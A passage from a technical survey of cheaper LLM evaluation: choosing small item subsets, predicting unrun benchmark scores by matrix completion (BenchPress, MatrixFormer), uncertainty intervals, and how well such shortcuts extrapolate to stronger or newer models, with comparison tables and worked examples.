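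The headline result is for HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 10,000 everyday situations for which a model picks the most plausible continuation. Wang and colleagues report that with about 50 items, 200 times fewer, 95% of the models keep their rank to within 5%. Keeping every model within 5% takes about 400 items. "Within 5%" presumably means 5% of the length of the ranking. On a list of 1,000 models, a model could then move 50 places and still count as preserved, and with 50 items another 50 models could move further. The result therefore concerns approximate positions on a long leaderboard. It doesn't mean that 50 questions preserve the exact order, the gaps between similar models, or the information about particular weaknesses in the other 9,950 questions.

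The score errors are a better guide to what selection adds. Wang and colleagues report root mean squared errors, shown here in points:

| Benchmark | Items kept | Random | metabench | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag | 200 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | 50 | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
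| MMLU | 50 | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| MMLU | 500 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

At the headline size, EssenceBench's error is only 12% lower than that of randomly chosen items. If two models' scores have independent errors of 2.26 points, the typical error in the gap between them is 3.2 points, which is too large for comparing close competitors. The method's advantage is much larger with 500 items, where it cuts the error by 39% on HellaSwag and 64% on GSM8K.

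The errors for random items are also surprisingly low. For a model that solves 80% of HellaSwag, a plain average of 50 random items has a standard error of 5.7 points, more than twice the 2.57 in the table, so the random baseline probably uses a fitted recovery rule too. Ling and colleagues used a plain average and found a mean absolute error of 2.67 points with about 200 HellaSwag items. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at this size, fitting the recovery rule reduces error more than the genetic search does, which lowers it only from 1.20 to 1.06.

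### Choosing items by content alone

For a new or private benchmark without past results, a tester can select items by facility location on prompt embeddings. They can also use Scales++, a 2025 method by Andrew Bean and colleagues that describes items by their cognitive demands. Random sampling is a strong competitor to such methods because it needs no past results either.

Ling and colleagues compared four content-based methods with random sampling and other methods on 12 text benchmarks. The four were facility location, *independent set*, *coverage* and *agreement*. Independent set links similar prompts and selects prompts with no links between them. Coverage repeatedly picks the prompt farthest from the last one chosen. Agreement favours prompts on which different parts of a small language model's attention mechanism disagree most. All four estimate the full score by a plain average. The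 mean absolute errors follow, with the average again taken over six sizes.

| Method | What it uses | 2% of items | 20% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | results of five models on a pool | 5.45 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 2.52 |
| ZipBench | full results of five models | 5.84 | 1.60 | 1.01 | 2.68 |
| Random | nothing | 6.18 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 2.89 |
| tinyBenchmarks | full results of five models | 6.07 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
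| Facility location | text | 8.41 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 5.10 |
| Coverage | text | 7.82 | 5.30 | 2.09 | 5.57 |
| Agreement | text | 9.28 | 4.38 | 2.00 | 5.62 |
| Independent set | text | 9.71 | 4.30 | 2.70 | 5.83 |
| EssenceBench | text and full results of five models | 10.00 | 6.22 | 2.97 | 7.02 |

All four content-based methods did worse than random sampling, even though they had more information. Increasing the subset from 2% to 20% of the items cut the error by a factor of 3.5 for random sampling but only by half for facility location, so part of facility location's error seems to be systematic. This is probably because spreading the selection over different kinds of text changes the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose 30% of a benchmark consists of near-identical easy questions. The full score counts all of them, but a method that avoids similar prompts will keep only a few, so its unweighted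 average will be too low for most models. Weighting items by cluster size, as Anchor Points does, might correct this, but Ling and colleagues didn't test such weights with the content-based methods.

Wang and colleagues found similar results when they selected items by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. On HellaSwag, this did about as well as random sampling. On MMLU, the error was 8.0 points with 50 items and still 6.8 points with 500, compared with 1.2 points for 500 random items.

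These results don't show whether Scales++ beats random sampling, because Ling and colleagues left it out of their comparison. An item's cognitive demands may track its difficulty better than its wording does. Facility location also beat random sampling in Yao and colleagues' test, where the embeddings covered the grading material as well as the question. But a tester with a new benchmark and no evidence about its items should prefer a random sample, and can improve on it by running a few probes that need little compute.

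### Why the comparisons disagree

The number of source models probably explains most of the conflict. With 10% of the items, tinyBenchmarks had a smaller mean absolute error than random sampling in Bowyer and colleagues' test, which used 30 source models (1.85 points against 2.80). It had a slightly larger error in Ling and colleagues' test on text benchmarks, which used five (3.26 against 3.17). The five-model version also fitted ten abilities, so it had to estimate 11 parameters for each item from five results. EssenceBench also beat random sampling in its developers' test on leaderboard data, but with five source models its average error was more than twice that of random items. When a search covers a huge number of subsets, many will fit five models by luck.

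Methods also differ in how well they work with little data. With 15 source models, Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR could no longer reliably identify the informative items, and tinyBenchmarks gave the smallest score errors but ranked models less well. When Ling and colleagues repeated their comparison on 12 benchmarks with up to 1,000 source models, the methods that learn from past results improved with more data, and BestRand remained comparable with the best of them. BestRand's advantage is therefore most relevant to costly agent benchmarks, on which few models have been tested.

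Errors are largest for the smallest subsets, so these dominate an average over sizes. Ling and colleagues set sizes as percentages, so a 2% subset has about 280 questions on MMLU but only one on their 60-question set from AIME, a mathematics competition. Larger subsets also make regression harder, because there are more weights to fit. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the subset at 50, 100 or 250 items, kernel ridge's advantage over the older methods shrank as the number of source models per item fell. This may be why Yauney and colleagues, whose methods mostly didn't fit a weight to each item, found that random sampling caught up at about 250 items, while EssenceBench's lead increased up to 500 items.

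"Random" can also refer to different procedures. Ling and colleagues take a plain average of the random items, as do Bowyer and colleagues in their table, while Wang and colleagues probably fit a curve. A selection method will look much better against a plain average than against regression on the same random items.

The choice of error measure alone can change whether careful selection beats random sampling. For normally distributed errors, the root mean squared error is about 25% larger than the mean absolute error, so figures from papers that use different measures aren't directly comparable. Bowyer and colleagues also give more weight to benchmarks on which models' scores are close together, whereas Ling and colleagues weight all benchmarks equally. Most importantly, a method can estimate scores more accurately without ranking models more accurately, as BestRand does.

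Comparing BestRand directly with ridge regression on a random sample, using 5, 30 and 300 source models, would resolve much of this, but neither group did so. Testers who already have a response matrix can make this comparison on their own benchmark with very little extra work. They can hold out some of the source models, estimate their full scores with each method, and check the estimates against the known scores.

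## Predicting the benchmarks that were not run

Public results usually give one score per benchmark instead of a result for every item, so a tester often has no response matrix, only a score matrix with many missing entries. *Matrix completion* estimates the missing entries from the known ones. The classic use is film recommendation, where a site predicts a viewer's rating from their other ratings and those of people with similar tastes. In a score matrix, models replace viewers and benchmarks replace films. A tester who has run a few benchmarks on a new model adds those scores as a new row, and the method estimates the rest.

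### One prediction, step by step

BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, first puts percentage scores on a log-odds scale, the *logit*:

$$\ell=\log\frac{s}{100-s}.$$

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 50% to 68%, and no prediction can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. BenchPress then standardizes each benchmark, using the mean and standard deviation of its known values. If $x_{mb}$ is the standardized value for model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the prediction is

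$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of all known values, and $\bar x_m$ and $\bar x_b$ are the averages for the model and the benchmark. The two brackets are the model's and the benchmark's *offsets*. The last two terms are a rank-2 remainder, which allows models to be better at some kinds of benchmark than at others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two terms because their matrix is effectively rank 2.

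Standardization sets the overall average and every benchmark's average to zero, so the prediction is the model's own average plus the remainder. BenchPress restores the benchmark's difficulty when it reverses the standardization and the logit.

BenchPress estimates the numbers $u$ and $v$ from the known scores by minimising the squared errors on those scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all the squared $u$ and $v$. Solving for both at once is hard, but with the benchmark numbers $v$ fixed, each model's $u$ can be found by a small ridge regression, and vice versa. *Alternating least squares* starts with random values, solves for every $u$, then for every $v$, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting values, so BenchPress averages the predictions from ten random starts.

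Suppose a new model has scores on three invented benchmarks, and the tester wants to predict its score on a fourth, which tests office tasks. BenchPress has already estimated the benchmark numbers in the last column.

| Benchmark | Score | Logit | Past mean (logit) | Past standard deviation | Standardized | After subtracting the model's average | $v_1$, $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1, 0 |
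| Coding | 70% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1, 0 |
| Science | 80% | 1.39 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Office tasks | unknown | | −0.60 | 0.80 | | | −0.7, 0.4 |

The model's average is 0.9, and it is somewhat better than that at mathematics and somewhat worse at coding. Ridge regression on the three leftover values gives $u_1 = 0.6/(2+0.1) \approx 0.29$ and $u_2 = 0$. The remainder for office tasks is −0.7 × 0.29 = −0.2, so the standardized prediction is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Reversing the standardization gives a logit of −0.60 + 0.80 × 0.7 = −0.04, or a score of 49%. Without the remainder, the prediction would be 53%.

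When only one of a model's scores is known, the model's average equals that score and the remainder is zero. BenchPress then predicts that the model is equally far above or below average on every benchmark. A regression would predict only half that distance on a benchmark that had a correlation of 0.5 with the known one.

### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, leaving about 15 visible for an average model. BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.63 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. They compared 84 combinations of score transformations and prediction methods. Regressions on the most closely correlated benchmarks were about as accurate, but they could not predict around 15% of the hidden scores because too few models had scores on both the benchmark being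 predicted and the one used to predict it.

GPT-5.5 also estimated the missing score from the known scores of the target model and of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5 had already learned about many of these models, and perhaps their published scores. That knowledge wouldn't help with a model nobody has written about yet.

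A prediction error of a few points is impressive only if scores vary by much more than that. On a matrix built from HELM results, BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median score. On Every Eval Ever, a larger collection with 653 models after filtering, BenchPress had an error of 2.89 points, compared with 7.00 for guessing the median. BenchPress therefore improved on guessing by much more on Every Eval Ever, although its own error was almost the same.

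The predictions also preserve most rankings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the hidden scores and compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, counting only pairs with at least one predicted score.

| Smallest true gap counted | Pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

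The pairs at least 5 points apart include many that are far apart and easy to order. If we treat these medians across benchmarks as overall rates, pairs between 2 and 5 points apart are ordered correctly roughly 64% of the time, and closer pairs are ordered no better than chance. The 92.1% figure also comes from the test with half of each model's scores known. With only five benchmarks chosen to preserve rankings, accuracy for pairs at least 5 points apart was 86.3%, or 84.5% with cheap benchmarks.

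### Which five benchmarks to run

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used greedy selection to find a compact suite that gives BenchPress a low median error. For each model, they hid all scores except those on the chosen benchmarks. The first five chosen were GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of the science benchmark GPQA), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), the Codeforces rating (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). These five gave a median error of 3.93 points. When they limited the search to cheap benchmarks, the selection was GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and AIME 2026, with a median error of 4.55 points.

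Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks. The best set had an error of 4.47 points and shared only three benchmarks with the set above. The exact list evidently matters little, and they advise repeating the search whenever the matrix changes.

Both medians are lower than the typical error on a predicted score because they count the probes' own scores as predictions with zero error. Five probes can supply at most 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%, so each reported median is at or above the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress actually predicted. If those errors are roughly bell-shaped, their median is at most about 5.0 points for the first set and 5.8 for the cheap one.

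The probes were also chosen because they did best on the same scores used to test them, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the results shouldn't be read as estimates for new data.

The same test probably exaggerates the lead over random probes, which was clear at every suite size. An average benchmark has scores for only 20 of the 84 models, so five random benchmarks reveal about one score per model. A widely reported benchmark such as GPQA Diamond reveals scores for many more models, which gives BenchPress more data to predict from and adds more zeros to the median. A tester who ran the five benchmarks would have all five scores, however the benchmarks were chosen.

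### Predicting models released later

The test closest to real use covered 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to the 23 to 59 models released earlier. They then gave BenchPress a random selection of the new model's scores and used it to predict the rest. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points after one known score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten.

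Revealed scores again count as zero error, and here the effect is much larger because each model has few scores in total. Grok 3 Beta has 21. After ten of them are known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the *smallest* error among the 11 scores that BenchPress had to predict. It was 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 known scores, so ten zeros barely move its median, which was 5.7 points. Grouping the published results by the number of scores shows the same pattern:

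| Known scores in total | Models | Median error after 1 known score | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 25 | 7 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 27 to 40 | 11 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 43 to 79 | 9 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

When one score is known, the models with the fewest scores are about as hard to predict as those with the most. When ten are known, the errors for the models with the fewest scores seem to be less than a third as large as for those with the most, and most of that difference must come from the zeros.

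The reported medians can be roughly corrected. The middle model of the 27 has 34 known scores. Once ten of these are revealed, its reported median is about the 31st percentile of the errors on the other 24. If the errors are bell-shaped, a reported median of 2.57 points means a typical error of about 4.3 points on the predicted scores. After five revealed scores, the corrected figure is about 5.7 points instead of 4.83, and after one it is still about 9.2. The first few scores therefore help a great deal, but going from five to ten helps much less than the published figures suggest.

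### Why Smola found so little to predict

On an earlier BenchPress matrix, Smola found no selection method that significantly beat random choice, and predictions from five benchmarks explained almost none of the variance. This result and a median error of 4.6 points can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because the two tests differ in so many ways.

Smola's matrix, the earlier of the two, had 83 models, 49 benchmarks and roughly 1,400 known scores. That is about 17 scores per model, compared with 31 in the later matrix.

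The predictors also started with very different amounts of information about each target model. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main test, BenchPress was given about 15 of the model's scores. Smola held out whole models and revealed only their available scores on the selected benchmarks. Only a third of the matrix was filled, so five benchmarks with typical coverage would supply fewer than two scores for an average model.

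Smola's predictor also has to estimate more from the data. It uses the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, 1,176 in all, and for many pairs, few models have scores on both. BenchPress relies mainly on the plain average of a model's standardized scores and estimates only two further numbers per benchmark. This average can't capture detailed relations between benchmarks, but it avoids the large errors that a few misestimated correlations can cause.

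Finally, a few large errors can make R² negative while barely changing the median error, because R² is calculated from squared errors. Suppose guessing the average is off by 10 points on each of 100 scores, and another method is off by 4.6 points on 90 of them and by 30 points on the other ten. The second method's median error is 4.6 points, less than half that of guessing. But its squared errors add up to about 10,900, compared with 10,000 for guessing, so its R² is −0.09.

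BenchPress makes more large errors than a bell curve would produce, though probably not as many as in this example. If its errors followed a bell curve, with a median error of 4.63 points, an interval 27 points wide would contain 95% of the true scores. BenchPress's 95% intervals are about 35 points wide.

The test on later releases removes one of these differences, because BenchPress also had to predict scores for whole models it had not seen. With five scores known, its typical error was still far below the roughly 10 points that guessing averages gave in the main test, so holding out whole models can't be the full explanation. The amount of data, the number of scores revealed, the predictor and the error measure all remain possible causes, and the published results don't separate them.

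The results differ on whether selection helps because Zeng and Papailiopoulos judged the chosen benchmarks on the same scores they used to choose them, whereas Smola judged them on other models.

### A better predictor on the same matrix

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) tested a different predictor, MatrixFormer, on Smola's matrices in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. It is a neural network with about 78 million parameters. They trained it on more than a million artificial matrices with entries removed in various patterns, so that it learned to fill gaps in general. It never trained on benchmark scores. To complete a matrix, it processes every cell separately, combines information along each row and then along each column, repeats this eight times, and outputs a probability distribution for each missing entry.

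Saha and colleagues gave MatrixFormer and Smola's predictor the same revealed scores from the same held-out models. The table shows root mean squared errors, in standard deviations, when 15 benchmarks were selected by mutual information.

| Score matrix | Share of cells known | MatrixFormer | Smola's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| MTEB, text embedding | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
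| Nine leaderboards merged | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Earlier BenchPress matrix | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

On the BenchPress matrix, Smola's predictor did about as badly as guessing each benchmark's average, as it had in Smola's own tests. MatrixFormer's squared error was 41% lower overall, and its error was smaller in 44 of the 45 combinations of selection rule and number of benchmarks. The matrix therefore contains usable structure that a method based on estimated correlations misses. On the complete MMLU matrix, where those correlations are easy to estimate, the simpler correlation-based formula was more accurate than MatrixFormer.

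Saha and colleagues also tried a version of Smola's predictor that works on logits, and its error on the BenchPress matrix rose to 1.312. The logit step alone is therefore unlikely to explain BenchPress's better results.

MatrixFormer's predictions are still imprecise, with an error of 0.907 standard deviations even when 15 of the 49 benchmarks are selected. This is partly because few of the scores are known, so those 15 benchmarks would supply only about five scores for an average model. Saha and colleagues also evaluate predictions for every held-out model, including those with no revealed scores, whereas Smola excludes those models.

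### What makes a score hard to predict

BenchPress's error varies about 40-fold across models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the data and measured how the error changed. They also correlated the error with properties of the models and benchmarks.

Removing three quarters of a benchmark's known scores made predictions for it worse, and so did removing every other benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. Removing the other benchmarks in the same subject category made no clear difference. A tester should therefore use a benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks, rather than its topic, to judge whether it can be predicted. Errors were also larger on benchmarks with widely spread scores, as expected when errors are measured in points.

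Some of the correlations are unreliable. Almost every benchmark correlates strongly with at least one other, with a median correlation of 0.97 for the closest match, but a correlation can be calculated from as few as five models with scores on both. Two unrelated benchmarks reach a correlation of 0.85 or more, positive or negative, in about 7% of random samples of five models. With over a hundred candidates, several would reach that level by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and WideSearch, a web search benchmark, which correlate at 0.99 across five strong models.

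Models were harder to predict when they had few known scores, when no similar model was in the matrix, and when all the models used for fitting were much older. Prediction errors were also larger for weak models and models without reasoning training. Removing the other models from the same company had no significant effect at the researchers' threshold of 0.01, but one of the two tests only just missed it (p = 0.011), so this is weak evidence that the company doesn't matter.

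### Trust probabilities and intervals

A tester deciding whether to skip a benchmark needs to know how far off the predicted score might be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate the size of the error without seeing the true score, and its output is a *risk score*, $r$. Its inputs are measures of how much BenchPress's prediction differs from those of 14 alternatives (two other penalty settings and 12 other completion methods) and of how well the matrix supports the prediction, such as the number of known scores and the closest correlations with other models and benchmarks.

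The *trust probability* converts a prediction's risk score into the chance that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the truth, such as 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate it as the share of past predictions with similar risk scores that were that close.

For the 90% interval, they divide the actual error of each past prediction by its risk score and find the value $q$ that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. The interval is then

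$$\hat s \pm q\,r.$$

If $q$ is 3 and a prediction of 70% has a risk score of 4, the interval runs from 58% to 82%. This method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which doesn't require normally distributed errors. The intervals contain about 90% of true scores on average if the new scores resemble those used to set $q$. The scores of a model unlike any in the matrix may not resemble them.

The risk score identifies the better predictions. The median error was 1.83 points for the most trusted fifth of predictions, 3.10 for the most trusted three fifths and about 4.6 for all of them. The spread of scores is one of the network's inputs, so the risk score may partly be picking out benchmarks with a narrow range of scores, where even a guess would come close.

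The 90% intervals are 27 points wide, so a typical prediction of 70% has a range of 56.5% to 83.5%. A tester can use this to see roughly where a model stands, but not to choose between two models with similar scores or confirm that a model is below a safety threshold a few points away.

New benchmarks are even harder to predict. In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only some of a benchmark's known scores and calculated 80% intervals. The median interval was 32 points wide with scores from 5 models, 25 points with 10, and 23 points with 20, so most of the improvement came from going from 5 to 10 models.

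## Whether compact suites stay valid for new models

Predicting a new model's scores can be as hard as predicting scores on a new benchmark. A recovery rule fitted to past results works only if the relations found in the source models also hold for the target model. The average score on randomly chosen items doesn't depend on those relations, and it is usually more accurate than a fitted rule when the target model is much stronger than the source models.

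### Four ways in which a model can be new

| The target model | What the tester assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| resembles past models and scores within their range | There are enough source models to estimate the relations well | With few source models, the estimates are mostly noise |
| belongs to a new family | Models from different developers find the same items hard | The new developer used different training data or had different priorities |
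| came out later | Relations between items, or between benchmarks, stay the same over time | Training methods change, or test questions leak |
| is stronger than every source model | The relations continue beyond the scores seen so far, and the chosen items are still hard enough | The model solves almost the whole compact suite |

A *family* is a group of related models, usually from one developer. One release can be new in several ways. A company's new flagship is usually stronger than its earlier models, but a small model released this year may be weaker than last year's best. Splitting source and target models by date therefore tests something different from splitting them by score.

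### Weak source models and strong target models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for estimating a target model's full benchmark score from its results on 50 items. They tested the methods on 19 benchmarks: six from HELM Lite, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, five from GLUE (an older suite of language-understanding tests), and ImageNet (a set of 50,000 images to classify). They had full results for between 83 and 448 models on each benchmark.

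They split the models in two ways. For *interpolation*, they drew three quarters of the models at random as source models and used the rest as targets. For *extrapolation*, they ranked the models by full score and used the bottom half as source models and the top 30% as targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows mean absolute errors in points, averaged over the benchmarks.

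| Choice of items | Recovery rule | Interpolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random | matrix completion with principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Random | augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
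| Lasso, a regression that drops most items | the same regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Optimised together with the weights | linear regression | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Anchor Points | weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points | linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks | gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

For interpolation, ridge regression on a single random sample did better than most of the elaborate methods. Its error was on average 37% lower than that of the plain average, compared with 30% lower for gp-IRT. Searching 10,000 random subsets increased the reduction only to 42%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the score matters much more than choosing the items.

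For extrapolation, the ranking was almost reversed. Ridge regression had about three times the error of the plain average, and the searched version, the best method for interpolation, did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 benchmarks. With 200 items instead of 50, the plain average's error fell by more than half, while ridge regression's fell by less than a fifth, so most of ridge regression's error must be systematic.

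Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even for interpolation. Their averages support this only for extrapolation. For interpolation, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the searched regression on 50 items.

The extrapolation split is a harsher test than most real releases, because it leaves out the models between the 50th and 70th percentiles. A developer testing a slightly improved model would probably see smaller errors.

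### Why regression underestimates strong models

Regression pulls estimates towards the average score of past models, and it does so more strongly when those models have similar scores. Suppose a tester predicts full scores from the average on a fixed sample of items, and that this average has an error that varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the past models' full scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the best slope is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9, and a new model that truly scores 70 gets an estimate of 68 on average. If the past models are all weak, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, the slope is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5, and the same new model gets an estimate of 55 on average.

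In this example, using four times as many items would raise the slope to 0.8 and the estimate to 64. The errors in the experiment fell much less than that, so the pull towards the mean can't be the only cause. The items that no source model solved are probably another. The regression can't learn a weight for them, so a strong model gets no credit for solving them, as happened to model F in the first invented benchmark.

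### The weighting estimator

*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* comes from research on missing data. The "propensity" is an item's chance of being in the sample. It is the same for every item in a simple random sample, so the method reduces to four steps:

1. Draw $n$ of the $N$ items at random and run the target model on them.
2. Fit a ridge regression with one row per item in the sample. The inputs are the source models' results on that item, and the output is the target model's result.
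3. Use the regression to predict the target model's result on every item in the benchmark, including those in the sample.
4. Correct the sample average by the difference between the predictions for the two groups of items.

Ordinary regression has one row per source model, so it learns how *past* models' answers relate to their full scores. The regression in step 2 instead learns from the target model's own answers. If $\bar x$ is the target model's average on the sample, and $\bar p$ is an average prediction, the estimate is

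$$\hat y=\bar x+\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{N}\Bigr)\bigl(\bar p_{\text{not run}}-\bar p_{\text{run}}\bigr).$$

For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and there is only one source model, which solved 500 of them. The tester draws 100 items, and by chance the source model solved 60 of these, so the sample is too easy. The target model solves 54 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40, for a sample average of 74%. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the regression predicts a 90% chance of success on items that the source model solved and 50% on the rest. Of the 900 items not run, the source model solved 440, so the average prediction for them is

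$$\frac{440\times0.9+460\times0.5}{900}\approx 69.6\%.$$

The correction is 0.9 × (69.6 − 74) = −4 points, which gives an estimate of 70%.

The formula can be rearranged to show why a bad predictor does limited harm:

$$\hat y=\bar p_{\text{all}}+(\bar x-\bar p_{\text{run}}).$$

The estimate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark, $\bar p_{\text{all}}$, plus the average error of the predictions on the sample, $\bar x - \bar p_{\text{run}}$. Suppose a predictor fixed in advance gives the target model 40% when its true score is 70%. On a random sample, the predictions will on average be 30 points too low, and adding those 30 points back gives 70%. The predictions cancel out however wrong they are, because $\bar p_{\text{run}}$ equals $\bar p_{\text{all}}$ on average and $\bar x$ equals the true score on average. They may not cancel if the tester picks items for their difficulty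 or informativeness, because the errors on those items may not be typical of the benchmark.

In practice the tester fits the predictor to the same sample, which introduces some bias, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Statisticians call such an estimator *consistent*. If a strong target model solves 95% of the items the source model solved and 95% of those it failed, the regression predicts about 95% for every item. The correction is then close to zero, and the estimate nearly equals the sample average.

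The gain over the plain average depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual results across items. The method removes at most $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$ of the variance. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a ρ of 0.7 lowers the typical error by about 29% and a ρ of 0.5 by about 13%. With 50 items, Zhang and colleagues measured similar reductions of 30% for interpolation and 13% for extrapolation. Past results therefore seem to help predict which items a stronger model will solve, but much less than they do for a similar model. With 200 items, the reduction for extrapolation was only 2%.

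Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target model resembled the source models. Their measure is the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

Two unrelated models that each solve 80% of the items would both succeed or both fail on 68% of them. If the two actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Almost every method except the plain average, including the weighting estimator, tended to have larger errors for target models with low similarity. On ImageNet, the weighting estimator with 50 items was more accurate on average than the plain average with 100 items, but the plain average with 100 items was more accurate for the least similar models.

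### Later tests on single benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the extrapolation test on seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, using 30 source models and 10% of the items. They drew the source models from the bottom half of the ranking, or from the bottom 70% in an easier version. In both versions, they tested on the top 30%.

| Method | Error: similar models | Error: source models from bottom 70% | Error: source models from bottom 50% | Kendall's coefficient: similar models | Kendall's coefficient: source models from bottom 50% |
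|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 | 0.835 | 0.511 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets with kernel ridge | 1.86 | 7.59 | 10.38 | 0.800 | 0.595 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 0.796 | 0.731 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 7.52 | 9.04 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| Random, plain average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Random, weighting estimator | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 0.770 | 0.767 |

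The best method for similar models, mRMR with kernel ridge, had nearly seven times the error when the source models came from the bottom half. Its error was lower on the easier split but still more than twice that of the plain average. The weighting estimator had the smallest error in both extrapolation tests, but its lead over the plain average could be due to chance.

The rankings also got worse. A systematic underestimate alone wouldn't cause this, because scoring every strong model 10 points too low would leave their order unchanged. Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much stronger model may solve every item in the compact suite. The medium-difficulty items that mRMR favours are easy for the strongest targets, so they do little to distinguish between them.

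tinyBenchmarks lost much less accuracy than the regression methods did, here and in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that its estimate gives more direct weight to the target model's own results, and that its logistic curve continues upward for abilities above those of the source models.

Testing on a new model family affected prediction error far less. Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, without restricting the range of scores. On the six benchmarks with enough data, the mean absolute error of mRMR with kernel ridge was 1.52 points on ordinary targets and 1.50 on held-out families. For tinyBenchmarks, it rose from 1.83 to 2.08. Open language models from different developers apparently fail on similar enough items that most of the relations used for prediction still hold for a new family.

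Ling and colleagues tested BestRand, which uses a few existing models to pick a representative random subset, under five kinds of shift. Three of the shifts concern the range of scores, one concerns model families, and one uses older source models and newer target models. The table shows mean absolute errors in points.

| Method | Middle to both extremes | Low to high scores | High to low scores | New families | Past to future |
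|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Random, plain average | 1.81 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 2.03 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.34 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 4.94 | 5.63 | 6.96 | 7.26 | 8.23 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 16.13 | 16.43 | 21.59 | 11.87 | 11.71 |

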